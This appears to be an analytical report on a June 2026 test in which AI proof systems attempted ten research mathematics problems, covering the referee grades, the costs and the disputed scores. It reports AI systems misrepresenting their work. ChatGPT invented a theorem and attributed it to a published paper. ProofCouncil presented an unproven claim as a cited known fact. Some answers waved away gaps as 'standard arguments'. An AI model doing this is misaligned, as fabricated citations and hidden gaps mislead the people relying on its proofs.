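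Problem 3 is about the worst chance, but the two questions are closely related. Your score falls below *p* exactly when the stakes on the losing bets add up to more than 1 − *p*. The worst split for you is therefore the best split for someone who scores whenever you lose. ChatGPT's lemma would imply a version of Csóka's conjecture that the referees thought was probably at least as hard to prove as the conjecture about sums. The rest of ChatGPT's argument seems correct, but it reduces the problem to a statement nobody knows how to prove.

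Momus proved the guarantee for *p* = 1/*n* with the same argument as Alon and his co-authors, but didn't cite them. It then conjectured that the guarantee holds only for these values and 0, but ProofCouncil's 2/7 is a counterexample. The rest of Momus's answer contained little beyond a published result.

### Problem 5: can a random system have two long-run patterns?

Problem 5 is about the temperature along a rod of length 1 whose ends stay at 0. The temperature *u* changes according to the equation

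∂*u*/∂*t* = ½ ∂²*u*/∂*x*² + δ₀(*u*) + noise.

The first term on the right comes from the ordinary heat equation and smooths out differences in temperature. The noise adds independent random changes in temperature at every point and moment. The middle term, the drift, pushes the temperature up only where it is exactly 0. The symbol δ₀ stands for an infinitely tall and narrow spike, the limit of a sequence of bumps that get taller and thinner while their area stays at 1.

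The question is whether this system has at most one invariant measure, which is a probability distribution that stays the same as the system runs. A simpler example is a machine that is either on or off. Each minute, it has a 10% chance of switching off if it is on and a 30% chance of switching on if it is off. If it has a 75% chance of being on now, the chance a minute later is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. This distribution is therefore invariant, and it is the only one that is.

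If we add a third state, "broken", which the machine can never enter or leave, the 75–25 distribution is still invariant, but so is the distribution in which the machine is certainly broken. The long-run behaviour then depends on where the machine starts.

In Problem 5, a state is a whole temperature profile along the rod. Without the drift, the invariant measure is a Gaussian distribution over profiles. With the drift, mathematicians already knew one invariant measure. It gives more weight to profiles that are positive along more of the rod, by a factor of at most *e*², or about 7.4. *From skew to reflected SPDEs* (2026) describes this measure and the Gaussian as equivalent, which means that the same sets of profiles have probability 0 under both. The remaining task was to rule out a second invariant measure on some set of profiles that, like the broken state of the machine, has probability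 0 under the known one.

### ProofCouncil's proof

ProofCouncil first had to control the drift. At any given time and point, the drift is either zero or infinite, so you can't estimate it directly. But the noise keeps moving the temperature away from 0, and the total drift over a period of time is finite.

One way to calculate that total is to cut the period into short pieces and replace the push on each piece with its expected value, given only what has happened up to the start of the piece. Averaging over the later noise spreads out the spike and gives a finite number. You then have to show that the errors go to zero as the pieces get shorter.

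Suppose there are *N* pieces, each with an error of about *N*^(−3/4), which is roughly the right size for this equation. If the errors all had the same sign, they would add up to about *N*^(1/4), which grows with *N*. If their signs are random, most of them cancel and the total is only about *N*^(−1/4). For 10,000 pieces, the total error would be about 10 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

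Khoa Lê's stochastic sewing lemma gives precise conditions under which this kind of cancellation works. ProofCouncil used it to prove Lemma 1, a bound on the drift that is the main technical step of its answer.

The next step uses Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random equation with and without a drift. If the drift is weak enough relative to the noise, adding it multiplies the probability of each possible path by a factor that you can write down. ProofCouncil used this to bound the relative entropy, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the entropy of one distribution relative to a second is finite, the first is absolutely continuous with respect to the second, which means that any event with probability zero under the second also has probability zero under the first.

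ProofCouncil concluded that, wherever the system starts, the distribution of the temperature profile after a finite time is absolutely continuous with respect to the Gaussian measure. This means the profile has probability 0 of being in any set that has Gaussian probability 0.

Uniqueness follows by a standard argument. The known invariant measure can't be split into smaller invariant measures, so a second invariant measure would have to be concentrated on a set of profiles that has probability 0 under the known one. That set also has probability 0 under the Gaussian measure. A system with the second distribution would have to stay in that set forever, but ProofCouncil had shown that no solution can be there at the later time, so the second measure can't exist.

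### How the human proof differs

Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti also proved that there is at most one invariant measure. In the statement he submitted before the test, Mattingly listed several classical methods for proving this, including one based on Girsanov's theorem, and said the drift was too irregular for them.

Another of these methods relies on the strong Feller property. Roughly, a system has this property if a tiny change in the starting profile changes the probability of any later event only slightly. Bounebache and Zambotti had earlier written that proving it seemed out of reach. The contributors instead used an asymptotic version, which requires this kind of smoothing only in the long run. They too needed estimates from a stochastic sewing lemma.

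ProofCouncil's proof uses the sewing lemma differently from the human proof, and its estimate allows a return to a more classical argument. Its intermediate result is also somewhat stronger, because absolute continuity holds after a finite time. Both proofs reach the same final conclusion.

All three referees rated ProofCouncil's answer essentially flawless and considered the proof new. They had some complaints about the writing. ProofCouncil didn't explain why Lemma 1 mattered before proving it, left some notation undefined, and should have cited Lê's paper where it used the lemma.

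This is better evidence of an original argument than the new family in Problem 3. ProofCouncil took a different route from the unpublished human proof, though it used known methods. The problem statement refers to a paper that Lê co-wrote about the same kind of equation, so a system that followed the reference had a good chance of finding the sewing lemma. ProofCouncil's original contribution was an estimate that made the known methods work together. Mattingly said the human proof had needed the right mix of people, because some contributors knew how to prove uniqueness and others knew how to prove the estimates.

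### Where the other answers to Problem 5 broke down

ChatGPT correctly identified absolute continuity from every starting profile as the key point. It then cited a theorem about the resolvent, which averages the system's distribution over future times, with less weight on more distant ones. ChatGPT claimed that the resolvent is absolutely continuous with respect to an invariant measure for every starting profile. The theorem guarantees this only for almost every starting profile, so there can be exceptions that have probability 0 under the invariant measure.

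The machine with the broken state shows why those exceptions matter. The 75–25 distribution gives "broken" probability 0, so a statement can hold for almost every starting state without holding for "broken". But the second invariant measure puts all its probability on "broken". Similarly, the theorem that ChatGPT cited does not rule out a second invariant measure on the exceptional profiles in Problem 5, while ProofCouncil's argument has no exceptions.

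The Moonshot harness proved that the known measure is invariant by replacing the spike with smooth bumps and taking a limit. That was already in the literature, and it doesn't show that no other measure is invariant. The harness then listed several conditions that would imply uniqueness but didn't show that this equation satisfies any of them.

Momus also constructed an invariant measure, again without citing the earlier work, but left large gaps in its proof that the measure is unique. For example, it did not fully prove that the system can get close to any temperature profile from any starting point, a property called topological irreducibility.

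## Which problems did no system solve, and where did the attempts fail?

No system solved Problem 4, 8 or 10. The twelve failed answers range from workable plans with unproved lemmas to an answer with two false inequalities on its first page.

### Problem 4: mapping one box onto another

Problem 4 is about maps from one four-dimensional box, *R*, onto another, *S*, that never increase the area of any surface. Such a map can stretch lengths, but if it evenly doubles them in one direction, it must shrink them to half or less in the other three. Otherwise, a flat surface containing the stretched direction and one of the others would grow.

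Call the sides of the first box *R*₁, *R*₂, *R*₃ and *R*₄, from shortest to longest, and those of the second *S*₁ to *S*₄. The map has to send the boundary of *R* to the boundary of *S* and cover *S* once overall. Larry Guth's problem concerns the case where *R* is much thinner than *S*, meaning that *R*₁ is at most *kS*₁ for some small constant *k*. The task is to prove that a single *k* works for all boxes, so that at least one of these inequalities always holds:

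*R*₃*R*₄ > *k* *S*₃*S*₄

*R*₁*R*₂*R*₃*R*₄ > *k* *S*₁*S*₂^(1/2)*S*₃^(3/2)*S*₄

The first inequality compares the boxes' largest faces. The second compares their volumes, because its right side is *k* times the volume of *S* times √(*S*₃/*S*₂). A map that never increases area can't increase volume either, so *R* always has at least as much volume as *S*. The second inequality requires *R* to have more volume than that when *S*₃ is much longer than *S*₂. For example, if *S* has sides 1, 1, 100 and 100, its volume is 10,000, but the right side of the inequality is 100,000*k*.

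The result is easy to prove for maps that only stretch or shrink each side evenly. To stretch a side of length 1/10 to length 1, such a map has to shrink the others by a factor of at least 10, so *R* needs sides of at least 1/10, 10, 1,000 and 1,000 to cover this *S*. The largest face of *R* is then at least 100 times as large as that of *S*. The general case is harder because a map can also bend and fold the box.

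Guth considers two-dimensional slices of *S* and the surface in *R* that maps to each slice. If all these surfaces have a large area, *R* must have a large volume. To show that the areas are large, Guth removes a slice and studies the space around it. That space has a kind of hole, much as a loop of string can get caught around a line removed from a room. Guth measures how the map wraps around such holes. This gives a lower bound on the three-dimensional volume needed to fill in the surface in *R*, and an earlier result about boxes converts that into a lower bound on the surface's area.

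Mathematicians already knew how to relate this kind of wrapping to area. Guth's new idea was to apply that relationship to the space around a slice. This distinguishes the problem from an easier one, already solved in all dimensions, in which the map only has to be defined on part of *R*. The result was the first of three new steps in a paper that Guth worked on as a postdoc and never published.

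### The four answers to Problem 4

ProofCouncil got furthest on Problem 4. The first half of its answer goes beyond the existing literature, and the answer states very clearly that it doesn't prove the full result. One referee found that the answer contained some of Guth's ideas but not the most novel one. ProofCouncil instead reduced the problem to a complicated inequality, and gave no reason to think the inequality was true or easier to prove. Abouzaid and colleagues write in their introduction that no system made substantial progress on the problem, which seems a little harsh given their own description of this answer.

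The Moonshot harness proved a different, weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. It spent a long time on an estimate of the volume needed to fill in a surface, which is also a step in Guth's proof, but never used the estimate.

ChatGPT invented a theorem that was essentially the problem itself and presented it as Proposition 9.1 of Guth's earlier paper *Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles*. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such statement.

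Momus's first page contains two false inequalities, which a referee refuted with a scaling check. If you multiply every side of both boxes by *c* and enlarge the map to match, the new map still never increases area and *R*₁ is still at most *kS*₁, so a true inequality must stay true for every *c*. But the left sides grow by *c*⁴ and the right sides by *c*⁵, so neither inequality can hold for every *c*.

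For example, suppose the left side starts at 1,000 and the right side at 10. When *c* = 200, the left side is 1,000 × 200⁴ and the right side is 10 × 200⁵, or 2,000 × 200⁴, which is twice as large. The inequality therefore fails for boxes that are big enough or small enough, depending on which side is supposed to be larger.

Guth's inequalities pass this check. Both sides of the first grow by *c*². In the second, the exponents on the right add up to 1 + 1/2 + 3/2 + 1 = 4, so both sides grow by *c*⁴. The text suggests that Momus noticed its mistake, and one referee gave it some credit for that.

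### Problem 8: extending a symmetry

In three-dimensional space, every line through the origin has a perpendicular plane through the origin, and every plane through the origin has a perpendicular line. Swapping each for the other reverses containment. If a line lies in a plane, the line perpendicular to that plane lies in the plane perpendicular to the original line. Swapping twice returns the original line or plane. Mathematicians call a swap with these two properties an order-reversing involution.

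A matroid is an abstract version of a collection of vectors that records only which sets of them are independent. Its flats are the sets that you can't enlarge without increasing their dimension. Some matroids have a map on their flats that reverses inclusion and is its own inverse.

A matroid also has a tropical linear space, a shape made of straight pieces. The space contains a smaller tropical linear space for each flat, and usually infinitely many others. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang asked whether an order-reversing involution on the flats always extends to all of these subspaces.

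For three vectors in a plane, no two of them parallel, the flats are the empty set, the three single vectors and the whole set. The tropical linear space is a tripod made of three rays that meet at a point, each with an endpoint at infinity. Those endpoints correspond to the three vectors, but every other point on the tripod is a subspace too.

Suppose the involution swaps the first two vectors and leaves the third alone. You can extend it by doing the same to the three rays of the tripod and swapping the whole tripod with the empty subspace. In higher dimensions, tropical lines might have to swap with tropical planes, and it is much less obvious that containment will reverse.

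Payne and Wang described the solution as three steps: realising that the answer is yes, constructing the extended map, and verifying that it sends tropical linear spaces to tropical linear spaces of the right dimension. They expected that an advanced graduate student in the area could solve the problem.

#### The debate over ProofCouncil's answer

ProofCouncil's proof depends on the claim that one of its equations describes a flag of valuated matroids. A valuated matroid is a matroid with numbers attached to its largest independent sets, and it determines a tropical linear space. A flag is a sequence of valuated matroids whose tropical linear spaces are nested. ProofCouncil presented the claim as a known fact and cited two sources, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant.

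ProofCouncil's critic had accepted the proof, but the referees concluded that the "fact" isn't in the literature. They thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to prove it. They came up with some ideas but became convinced that a proof would take substantial work. They debated between major revisions and rejection, and the editors chose rejection.

The Moonshot harness's answer had major gaps or incomprehensible explanations in two lemmas, and some of its correct proofs were hard to follow. It still qualified for major revisions because both referees thought its ideas made real progress, thought an expert could turn them into a complete proof with substantial effort, and found no serious problems with its citations.

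The two answers differ only slightly. Both had a plausible plan with a gap that only an expert could fill, if anyone could. Unlike the other answer, the harness's answer did not present the gap as already filled by someone else.

ChatGPT wrote a readable answer but left out the crucial step. It covered the easy material at length, then claimed in one vague paragraph that the rest followed from standard arguments, citing important works that had nothing to do with the claim. Momus tried to prove that the answer was no, and the referees could not make sense of some of its sentences.

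*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this kind of gap from one of the failed answers to Problem 8, without naming the system. The answer states, with no calculation or argument, that the relation between a space and its subspace is reversed, which is more or less what it was supposed to show.

#### Was the forecast too optimistic?

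Before the test, Payne and Wang estimated that a sufficiently advanced AI system had a 60–70% chance of completing the first two steps and a 40–50% chance of producing a clear and correct verification. None of the four systems produced such a verification.

The 40–50% forecast may have meant the chance of a complete solution, in which case four independent attempts would all fail 6–13% of the time. It may instead have meant the chance of completing the verification after getting the first two steps right. The chance of a complete solution would then be only 24–35%, and four independent attempts would all fail 18–33% of the time. Three of the systems relied on the same model, so the attempts weren't independent, and all four were more likely to fail together than these figures suggest. Four failures therefore don't show that the forecast was wrong. Payne and Wang were right that the verification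 would be the harder part.

### Problem 10: building a large algebra from small ones

A graph product combines several von Neumann algebras, one at each vertex of a graph, into a single larger algebra. Elements from two vertices commute, meaning *xy* = *yx*, if an edge joins the vertices, and otherwise satisfy no such relation.

The task in Problem 10 is to prove that the large algebra is "properly proximal" when the graph has at least three vertices and is irreducible. A graph is irreducible if you can't divide its vertices into two groups so that every vertex in one is joined to every vertex in the other. A row of four vertices, *a*–*b*–*c*–*d*, is irreducible, but a row of three, *a*–*b*–*c*, is not, because *b* is joined to both of the others. The small algebras must also meet a technical condition that excludes trivial ones such as the complex numbers.

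The definition of "properly proximal" is hard, and getting it right was part of the test. *Properly proximal countable measured groupoids* (2026) defines it for an algebra *M* using the "small-at-infinity boundary" of *M*, which is a space of operators. A state on this boundary assigns an average value to each operator. *M* is properly proximal if no state both gives *xT* and *Tx* the same average for every *x* in *M* and every *T* in the boundary, and satisfies a continuity condition on *M*.

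To define the boundary, you choose which operators to treat as negligible. The usual choice is the compact operators, which finite matrices can approximate. Choosing a larger collection, called a boundary piece, gives a weaker property, proper proximality relative to that piece.

Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Zhiyuan Yang prove the weaker property and then strengthen it. They first split the large algebra into two parts at a vertex. According to *Graph products of operator algebras* (2014), one part comes from the vertex and its neighbours, the other comes from everything except the vertex, and they share the algebra of the neighbours. For example, splitting *a*–*b*–*c*–*d* at *a* gives one part from *a* and *b* and another from *b*, *c* and *d*, which share the algebra of *b*. By splitting at different vertices, they show that the large algebra is properly proximal relative to boundary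 pieces that come from each vertex and its neighbours.

The second step is to show that these pieces have only the compact operators in common. The graph gives a rough idea why. In the row of four, no vertex belongs to all four of the sets {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*b*, *c*, *d*} and {*c*, *d*}. To extend this argument to operators, Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Yang prove that certain projections associated with the pieces commute, which they describe as the more subtle part.

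#### Two workable plans

ProofCouncil and ChatGPT both had a sound overall plan for Problem 10 but didn't carry it out. One referee estimated that ProofCouncil's answer would take two days to a week to repair, and said only a few experts could understand it as written. The other found part of a key definition missing and the calculations based on it confusing and unjustified, but thought the work might still lead to a publishable paper.

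ChatGPT didn't prove the two lemmas at the centre of its proof. One referee wrote that it "does not prove at all the main technical result needed" and that it instead cited a paper without any hint of how to apply it. The referee agreed that the approach works but said making it work was neither obvious nor routine. Another referee recommended major revisions instead of rejection only because the rest of the strategy was coherent.

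The Moonshot harness didn't answer the question, and one referee said it failed to meet "even the most basic standards of rigor". Momus worked from a definition of proper proximality that it had invented, so its strategy had nothing to do with the problem. Barkallah and colleagues, who collected errors from the referee reports, also list an imprecise and incorrect definition of a boundary piece in one of the answers to Problem 10.

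### How did partial progress count?

An answer could get zero points for very different reasons. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* lists the referees' individual recommendations. On these three problems, five answers had at least one referee who wanted major revisions:

| Answer | Referees' recommendations | Editorial decision |
|---|---|---|
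| 4A (ProofCouncil) | Major, reject | Reject |
| 8A (ProofCouncil) | Major, major, reject | Reject |
| 8B (Moonshot harness) | Major, major | Major |
| 10A (ProofCouncil) | Major, major | Major |
| 10C (ChatGPT) | Major, major, major | Major |

Two of the three referees of 8A wanted major revisions, but the editors sided with the third, who gave it a lower grade. A majority vote would have changed 8A's grade but not ProofCouncil's score. The editors didn't always choose the lower grade. According to the same study, they passed the Moonshot harness's badly written answer to Problem 7 even though one of its three referees wanted major revisions.

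The grades measure how far an answer is from a complete proof, not how much it proves. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 4 went beyond the published results and included an honest account of what was missing, but it gave no credible way to prove the rest, and the editors rejected it. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 10 got a higher grade, even though it left its central lemmas unproved, because someone else could see how to finish it.

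It makes sense to give all of these attempts zero in a count of solved problems, because a mathematician who needs a lemma can't use a proof with a gap. But a partial result can help someone working on the problem. In ProofCouncil's trial runs on open problems, the mathematicians who reviewed 21 answers found useful partial progress in eight, and some told Schmitt and colleagues that an answer had narrowed down where to look next.

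A partial proof is much less useful if its gaps aren't marked. ProofCouncil marked the gap in its answer to Problem 4, but on Problem 8 the referees had to discover that a cited result wasn't in the literature, and then work out whether it was true. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the test's main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

AI checkers can't yet replace the referees. Barkallah and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 13 failed and three flawless answers from the second batch. It found 54% of the errors the referees had identified when it read each proof as a whole, and 66% when it first rewrote the proof as self-contained steps and checked them one by one. In both cases, about a quarter of the errors it reported didn't match any the referees had found.

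### Why did all four systems fail?

Schmitt told Castelvecchi that on some problems the systems were missing "one more critical and unexpected idea" that the human solution used to close the last gap. On others, Schmitt said, they had the right basic approach but failed to work out all the details.

The first explanation fits Problem 4, where ProofCouncil had some of Guth's ideas but not the decisive one. The second fits Problems 8 and 10, although the missing parts were more than "details". ChatGPT's unproved lemmas were the main technical content of Problem 10, and the referees of 8A tried for a long time to fill its gap but couldn't.

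Both explanations describe only the better answers. Some others were further from a solution than one idea or a few details. Momus tried to prove a false statement on Problem 8 and used the wrong definition on Problem 10, and the Moonshot harness proved the wrong theorem on Problem 4.

Lauren Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, either in subject or in the ideas they needed, but weren't necessarily harder. Problem 4 supports this, since its solution needed a new idea about the space around a slice.

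Problem 8 is a less clear case. In *Lorentzian polynomials and the incidence geometry of tropical linear spaces*, Wang (2024) had already studied how tropical linear spaces contain one another. Wang introduced adjoints for these spaces, generalising a construction for matroids, and showed that some expected properties hold for spaces that have adjoints. A system that searched for the subject could have found this closely related paper by one of the problem's contributors. But Wang also showed that some familiar properties of ordinary linear spaces fail for tropical ones, which is a good reason not to trust an appeal to "standard arguments".

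Problem 10 is the hardest to reconcile with Williams's explanation. Ding and Kunnawalkam Elayavalli published the corresponding argument for groups in 2024, and the contributors' proof follows the same outline. But arguments about groups often don't carry over to von Neumann algebras, and the contributors had to find new ones for several steps. Adapting an existing argument in this way succeeded on Problem 2, probably because it left less to do.

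The explanation fits individual steps better than whole problems. On Problems 8 and 10, the better answers failed at a step that nobody had published. A version of one such step for Problem 10 appeared soon afterwards in *Relative biexactness and mixing in von Neumann algebras* (June 2026), which proves that the projections for two subgraphs of a graph product commute. This is close to what Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Yang needed, but the paper almost certainly came too late for the test.

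But a missing published step can't be the whole explanation either, because ProofCouncil proved a new estimate of its own on Problem 5. Later results suggest that the limit was partly the model. The UCLA harness Ansatz passed all ten problems in September, running on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no web access to look up the human solutions during the run, though the model could have seen them in training. According to the UCLA study, its runs on Problems 8 and 10 took only about 44 minutes each. Four reduced versions of Ansatz also solved Problem 8, and two of them solved Problem 10.

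Problem 4 was still much harder. None of the reduced versions solved it, and the full system failed in its first run, which lasted nearly six hours. An operator then made it consult the model about its overall strategy, and it resumed and found a proof in a second run of about two hours.

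## Why was the best score reported as "six or seven"?

ProofCouncil solved six of the ten problems and returned nothing on Problem 6. The "seven" in Scientific American's "six or seven" probably comes from assuming that it would have solved that problem too. The magazine instead said that some answers were close to the pass mark, but the referees' grades don't support that explanation.

### What went wrong on Problem 6

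ProofCouncil needs OpenAI's API for every draft and every review. On Problem 6, the API kept returning errors until the harness timed out. Abouzaid and colleagues quote an example, a general server error with advice to retry the request. Schmitt and colleagues describe repeated timeout errors from which their system did not recover.

The referees therefore had nothing to grade. ProofCouncil's log has no token count or cost for Problem 6 either, so the published figures don't show how far it got. It probably failed before finishing a first draft. On Problem 3, the harness submitted its latest draft even though its critic had rejected it, and it could presumably have done the same here with any draft it had finished.

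The team had seen failures like this before. In the first of its three large trial runs, execution errors left three of the ten problems without any output. After the June test, a new member, David Holmes of Leiden University, improved how the software resumes interrupted runs.

One can argue that the blank should count as a failure, because each team had to supply software that could run unattended for up to a day, and that includes coping with server errors. The Moonshot harness relied on the same API and answered all ten problems, though it ran on a different machine and perhaps at a different time. But a mathematician whose run crashed would simply start it again, so the blank is evidence about ProofCouncil's reliability in June, not its ability to prove the statement.

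### Would ProofCouncil have solved it?

Abouzaid and colleagues found it plausible that ProofCouncil would have received "essentially flawless" on Problem 6. They pointed out that ProofCouncil was built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, whose answer to Problem 6 was flawless, and that the referees had rated ProofCouncil at least as highly as ChatGPT on every other problem.

The individual recommendations listed in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* support this. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT tied on Problems 1, 9 and 10, and ProofCouncil did better on the other six. Its lead on Problem 2 was slight. Both answers needed minor revisions, but the referees asked ProofCouncil only for better citations and ChatGPT for mathematical corrections.

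Most of those nine problems are weak evidence about Problem 6, though. The relevant evidence is how often ProofCouncil solved problems that ChatGPT could solve without a harness. Apart from Problem 6, there were four of these (Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9), and ProofCouncil solved them all.

If you start with no idea of the success rate and then see *n* successes in *n* attempts, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For four out of four, that is 5/6, or 83%. The Moonshot harness also solved every problem that ChatGPT solved, including Problem 6. Counting both harnesses gives nine out of nine, and an estimate of 10/11, or 91%. These figures are rough, because the rule assumes that the attempts are independent and the problems equally hard.

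A correct proof from ProofCouncil would probably have received the top grade too, because the referees for Problem 6 were not strict about writing. They rated the two correct answers "essentially flawless" in all six of their recommendations, even though the Moonshot harness's proof was hard to follow.

#### Evidence from later attempts

The best later evidence in ProofCouncil's favour is the stronger theorem, covering any number of bad vertices, that Greene and two colleagues published in October. One of those colleagues, Ahmad Issa, first obtained a proof using ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

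The AI proof chose a vertex using the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices, and then showed by induction on the tree that the vertex was irreducible. Greene and colleagues write that the choice of theorem looked like "a stroke of genius" but turned out to be unnecessary. They kept the induction but chose the vertex more simply, by putting all the products of vertices in a matrix, inverting it and finding the largest number on the diagonal.

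For example, the two-vertex tree described earlier, with weights 2 and 1, has a matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The inverse has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Its diagonal entries are 1 for *u* and 2 for *v*, so the theorem correctly gives *v* as the irreducible vertex.

ProofCouncil's main model therefore helped prove more than Problem 6 asked for. But Greene and colleagues don't say how much guidance Issa gave it, and ProofCouncil used Opus 4.7, not Opus 4.8.

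The later UCLA systems had mixed results on Problem 6. Ansatz solved it in under half an hour with about 12 million tokens, fewer than it used on any of the other nine problems. But Plain, the simplest system in the comparison, failed. So did a version of Ansatz that could not consult a model about its overall strategy, even though that version solved Problem 5 and ran on a newer model than ProofCouncil's. Human referees did not check these results, but the results suggest that a system can be strong on other problems and still fail this one.

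So ProofCouncil would probably have passed. Schmitt and colleagues left Problem 6 out of their analysis because they considered it uninformative about their system, and they don't report another attempt. A new attempt would be hard to interpret now that the human solution is public.

### ChatGPT's second try

In a footnote about running times, Abouzaid and colleagues say that ChatGPT's answer to Problem 6 came from a retry and that nobody recorded how long it took. They don't say what went wrong the first time.

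If the first request returned nothing, the retry gave ChatGPT the one attempt that the rules allowed. But if it returned a bad proof, ChatGPT had a second chance that the other systems didn't get. A system with a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in two independent attempts.

A server error seems the more likely reason, because the organisers allowed only one attempt per problem and ProofCouncil had trouble with the same API. Even if so, the organisers treated the two systems unequally, accepting a repeat of ChatGPT's failed request while ProofCouncil's failed run stayed blank.

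Retrying ChatGPT meant resending one prompt, while retrying ProofCouncil meant restarting a harness that could run for up to 24 hours. A rerun would still probably have been cheap, since ProofCouncil cost only $36 to $86 per problem on the four that it and ChatGPT both solved. There was probably also time for one in the three days between the last runs and the refereeing. The organisers did make allowances for smaller technical faults, such as minor errors that stopped a LaTeX file from compiling.

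ProofCouncil beat ChatGPT by six to five in the published scores. Applying the same retry rule to both systems would have widened that lead or left it unchanged. Without retries, the score would have been six to four. With a retry for both, it would have been seven to five if ProofCouncil's retry succeeded and six to five if it failed.

### Were some answers too close to call?

Joseph Howlett, who wrote the Scientific American article, says the scores include ranges because some answers were on the edge of needing more than minor revisions.

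The referees' recommendations don't show this for either system that the magazine scored. All 15 recommendations on ProofCouncil's six passing answers were passing grades, and all seven on its three failing answers were failing grades. For ChatGPT, all 12 recommendations on its passing answers were passing grades, and all 14 on its failing answers were failing grades.

ProofCouncil would have needed a pass on Problem 4, 8 or 10 to reach seven. But the debate over its answer to Problem 8 was between two failing grades, and both recommendations on Problem 10 were for major revisions.

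Doubt about ProofCouncil's partial answer to Problem 3, its most debatable pass, does not explain the "six or seven". If the editors had been unsure about that answer, the score would have been "five or six".

The explanation fits ChatGPT's "four or five" slightly better. The referees chose not to lower ChatGPT's grade on Problem 2 for a wrong reference, which might count as a borderline pass. That decision doesn't help explain ProofCouncil's score.

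Only the Moonshot harness's answer to Problem 7 received recommendations on both sides of the pass mark, and Scientific American gave no score for that system. That answer couldn't have affected the combined score either, because the other three systems also solved Problem 7.

The magazine's explanation also fits poorly with the combined score, which is the number of problems solved by at least one system. No system solved Problem 4, 8 or 10, so an extra pass for ProofCouncil on any of them would have raised the combined score from seven to eight. Scientific American reported it as "six to seven".

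### The ranges fit Problem 6

Scientific American gave scores of six to seven for ProofCouncil, four to five for ChatGPT, and six to seven for all the systems together. All three scores are ranges because of how Problem 6 was treated.

| Treatment of Problem 6 | ProofCouncil | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | All systems together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Count only the answers that systems returned | 6 | 5 | 7 |
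| Also assume that ProofCouncil would have passed | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Range in the magazine | 6–7 | 4–5 | 6–7 |

The first row gives the lower end of every range and the third row gives the upper end. No source states this explanation. It is inferred from the arithmetic, but no other single problem would account for all the ranges.

To get from the published scores to the lower ends, you have to remove a problem that ChatGPT solved and ProofCouncil didn't, and Problem 6 is the only one. To get to the upper ends, you have to give ProofCouncil another pass without raising the combined score. That pass has to be on a problem that another system solved, and Problem 6 is again the only one.

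The magazine's explanation could still hold if we make two assumptions instead of one, leaving out Problem 6 altogether and treating Problem 10 as the borderline case. Accepting the answers to Problem 10 would then raise ProofCouncil from six to seven, ChatGPT from four to five, and the combined score from six to seven. But this treats two answers as nearly passing when every referee who recorded a recommendation on them chose a failing grade.

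The headline is a small hint that someone had a score of seven in mind, because on a common American grading scale 70% is a C– and 60% is a D–.

### Six or seven in later reports

Most later counts use six. Castelvecchi, writing in *Nature* two days after the results, reported six out of ten. Schmitt and colleagues claim six for their own system, although they had the most to gain from claiming seven. In October, the UCLA group that built Ansatz also counted six passes for ProofCouncil and explicitly kept Problem 6 in the total of ten. In Harvard's account of the test, Moskowitz calls ProofCouncil the most successful system but gives no score.

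The exception is First Proof, the organiser. In its October press release on the third batch, it wrote that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each answered two more problems correctly than in the previous batch, reaching nine and seven. That implies scores of seven and five in June. Under the June decisions, OpenAI's model did score five, but ProofCouncil scored six, so it improved by three problems, not two.

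A change in the pass mark can't explain the difference. First Proof's press release doesn't convert the June grades to October's scale, but if "major revisions" were worth the 0.5 needed to pass in October, ProofCouncil's and ChatGPT's answers to Problem 10 would both pass. ChatGPT's June score would then be six, only one lower than its October score.

The organisers may instead have credited ProofCouncil with Problem 6, in line with their view in June that it would plausibly have got the top grade. The numbers in the press release match the upper ends of Scientific American's ranges. The press release doesn't explain the comparison, so it could also be a mistake.

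If the score of seven includes a credit for a tenth problem, the press release combines a score for ten problems with a cost for nine. The $3,200 it gives as ProofCouncil's June cost is the rounded bill for nine problems, and nobody has a cost, a log or a proof for the tenth.

Six is therefore the right score to quote, preferably with a note that a technical failure left one problem unanswered. The rough estimates above give an expected score of about 6.8 or 6.9 with a working API, so seven is a reasonable forecast, but no referee graded a seventh solution.

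## Did the harnesses do better than the model they were built on?

ProofCouncil did better than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its main base model, but the Moonshot harness did not. ProofCouncil answered nine problems, because OpenAI's API failed on Problem 6. It solved six of the nine, including all four that ChatGPT solved. Across the full test, the Moonshot harness solved the same five problems as ChatGPT at 41 times the cost.

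Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that academic teams can build harnesses that do better mathematics than their base models, but at a substantial cost. In June, only one of the two harnesses we can check did better than its base model. We can't check the third, Momus, because it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nobody entered on its own.

### What the runs cost

| System | Total cost | Running time | Problems solved | Cost per solved problem |
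|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | $3,186 | 22.9 hours | 6 | $531 |
| Moonshot harness | $4,799 | 23.1 hours | 5 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $117 | 5.8 hours | 5 | $23 |
| Momus | $1,014 | 7.8 hours | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil's total covers nine problems, while the others cover ten. Momus's logs recorded only token counts, so Abouzaid and colleagues estimated its cost by multiplying those counts by Google's list prices.

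The totals leave out the cost of developing the harnesses and of Amazon's servers, which was less than $35 for all the runs together. Schmitt and colleagues put the cost of ProofCouncil's trial runs at about $213 per problem. For 33 problems, that is roughly $7,000, more than twice the cost of the test itself.

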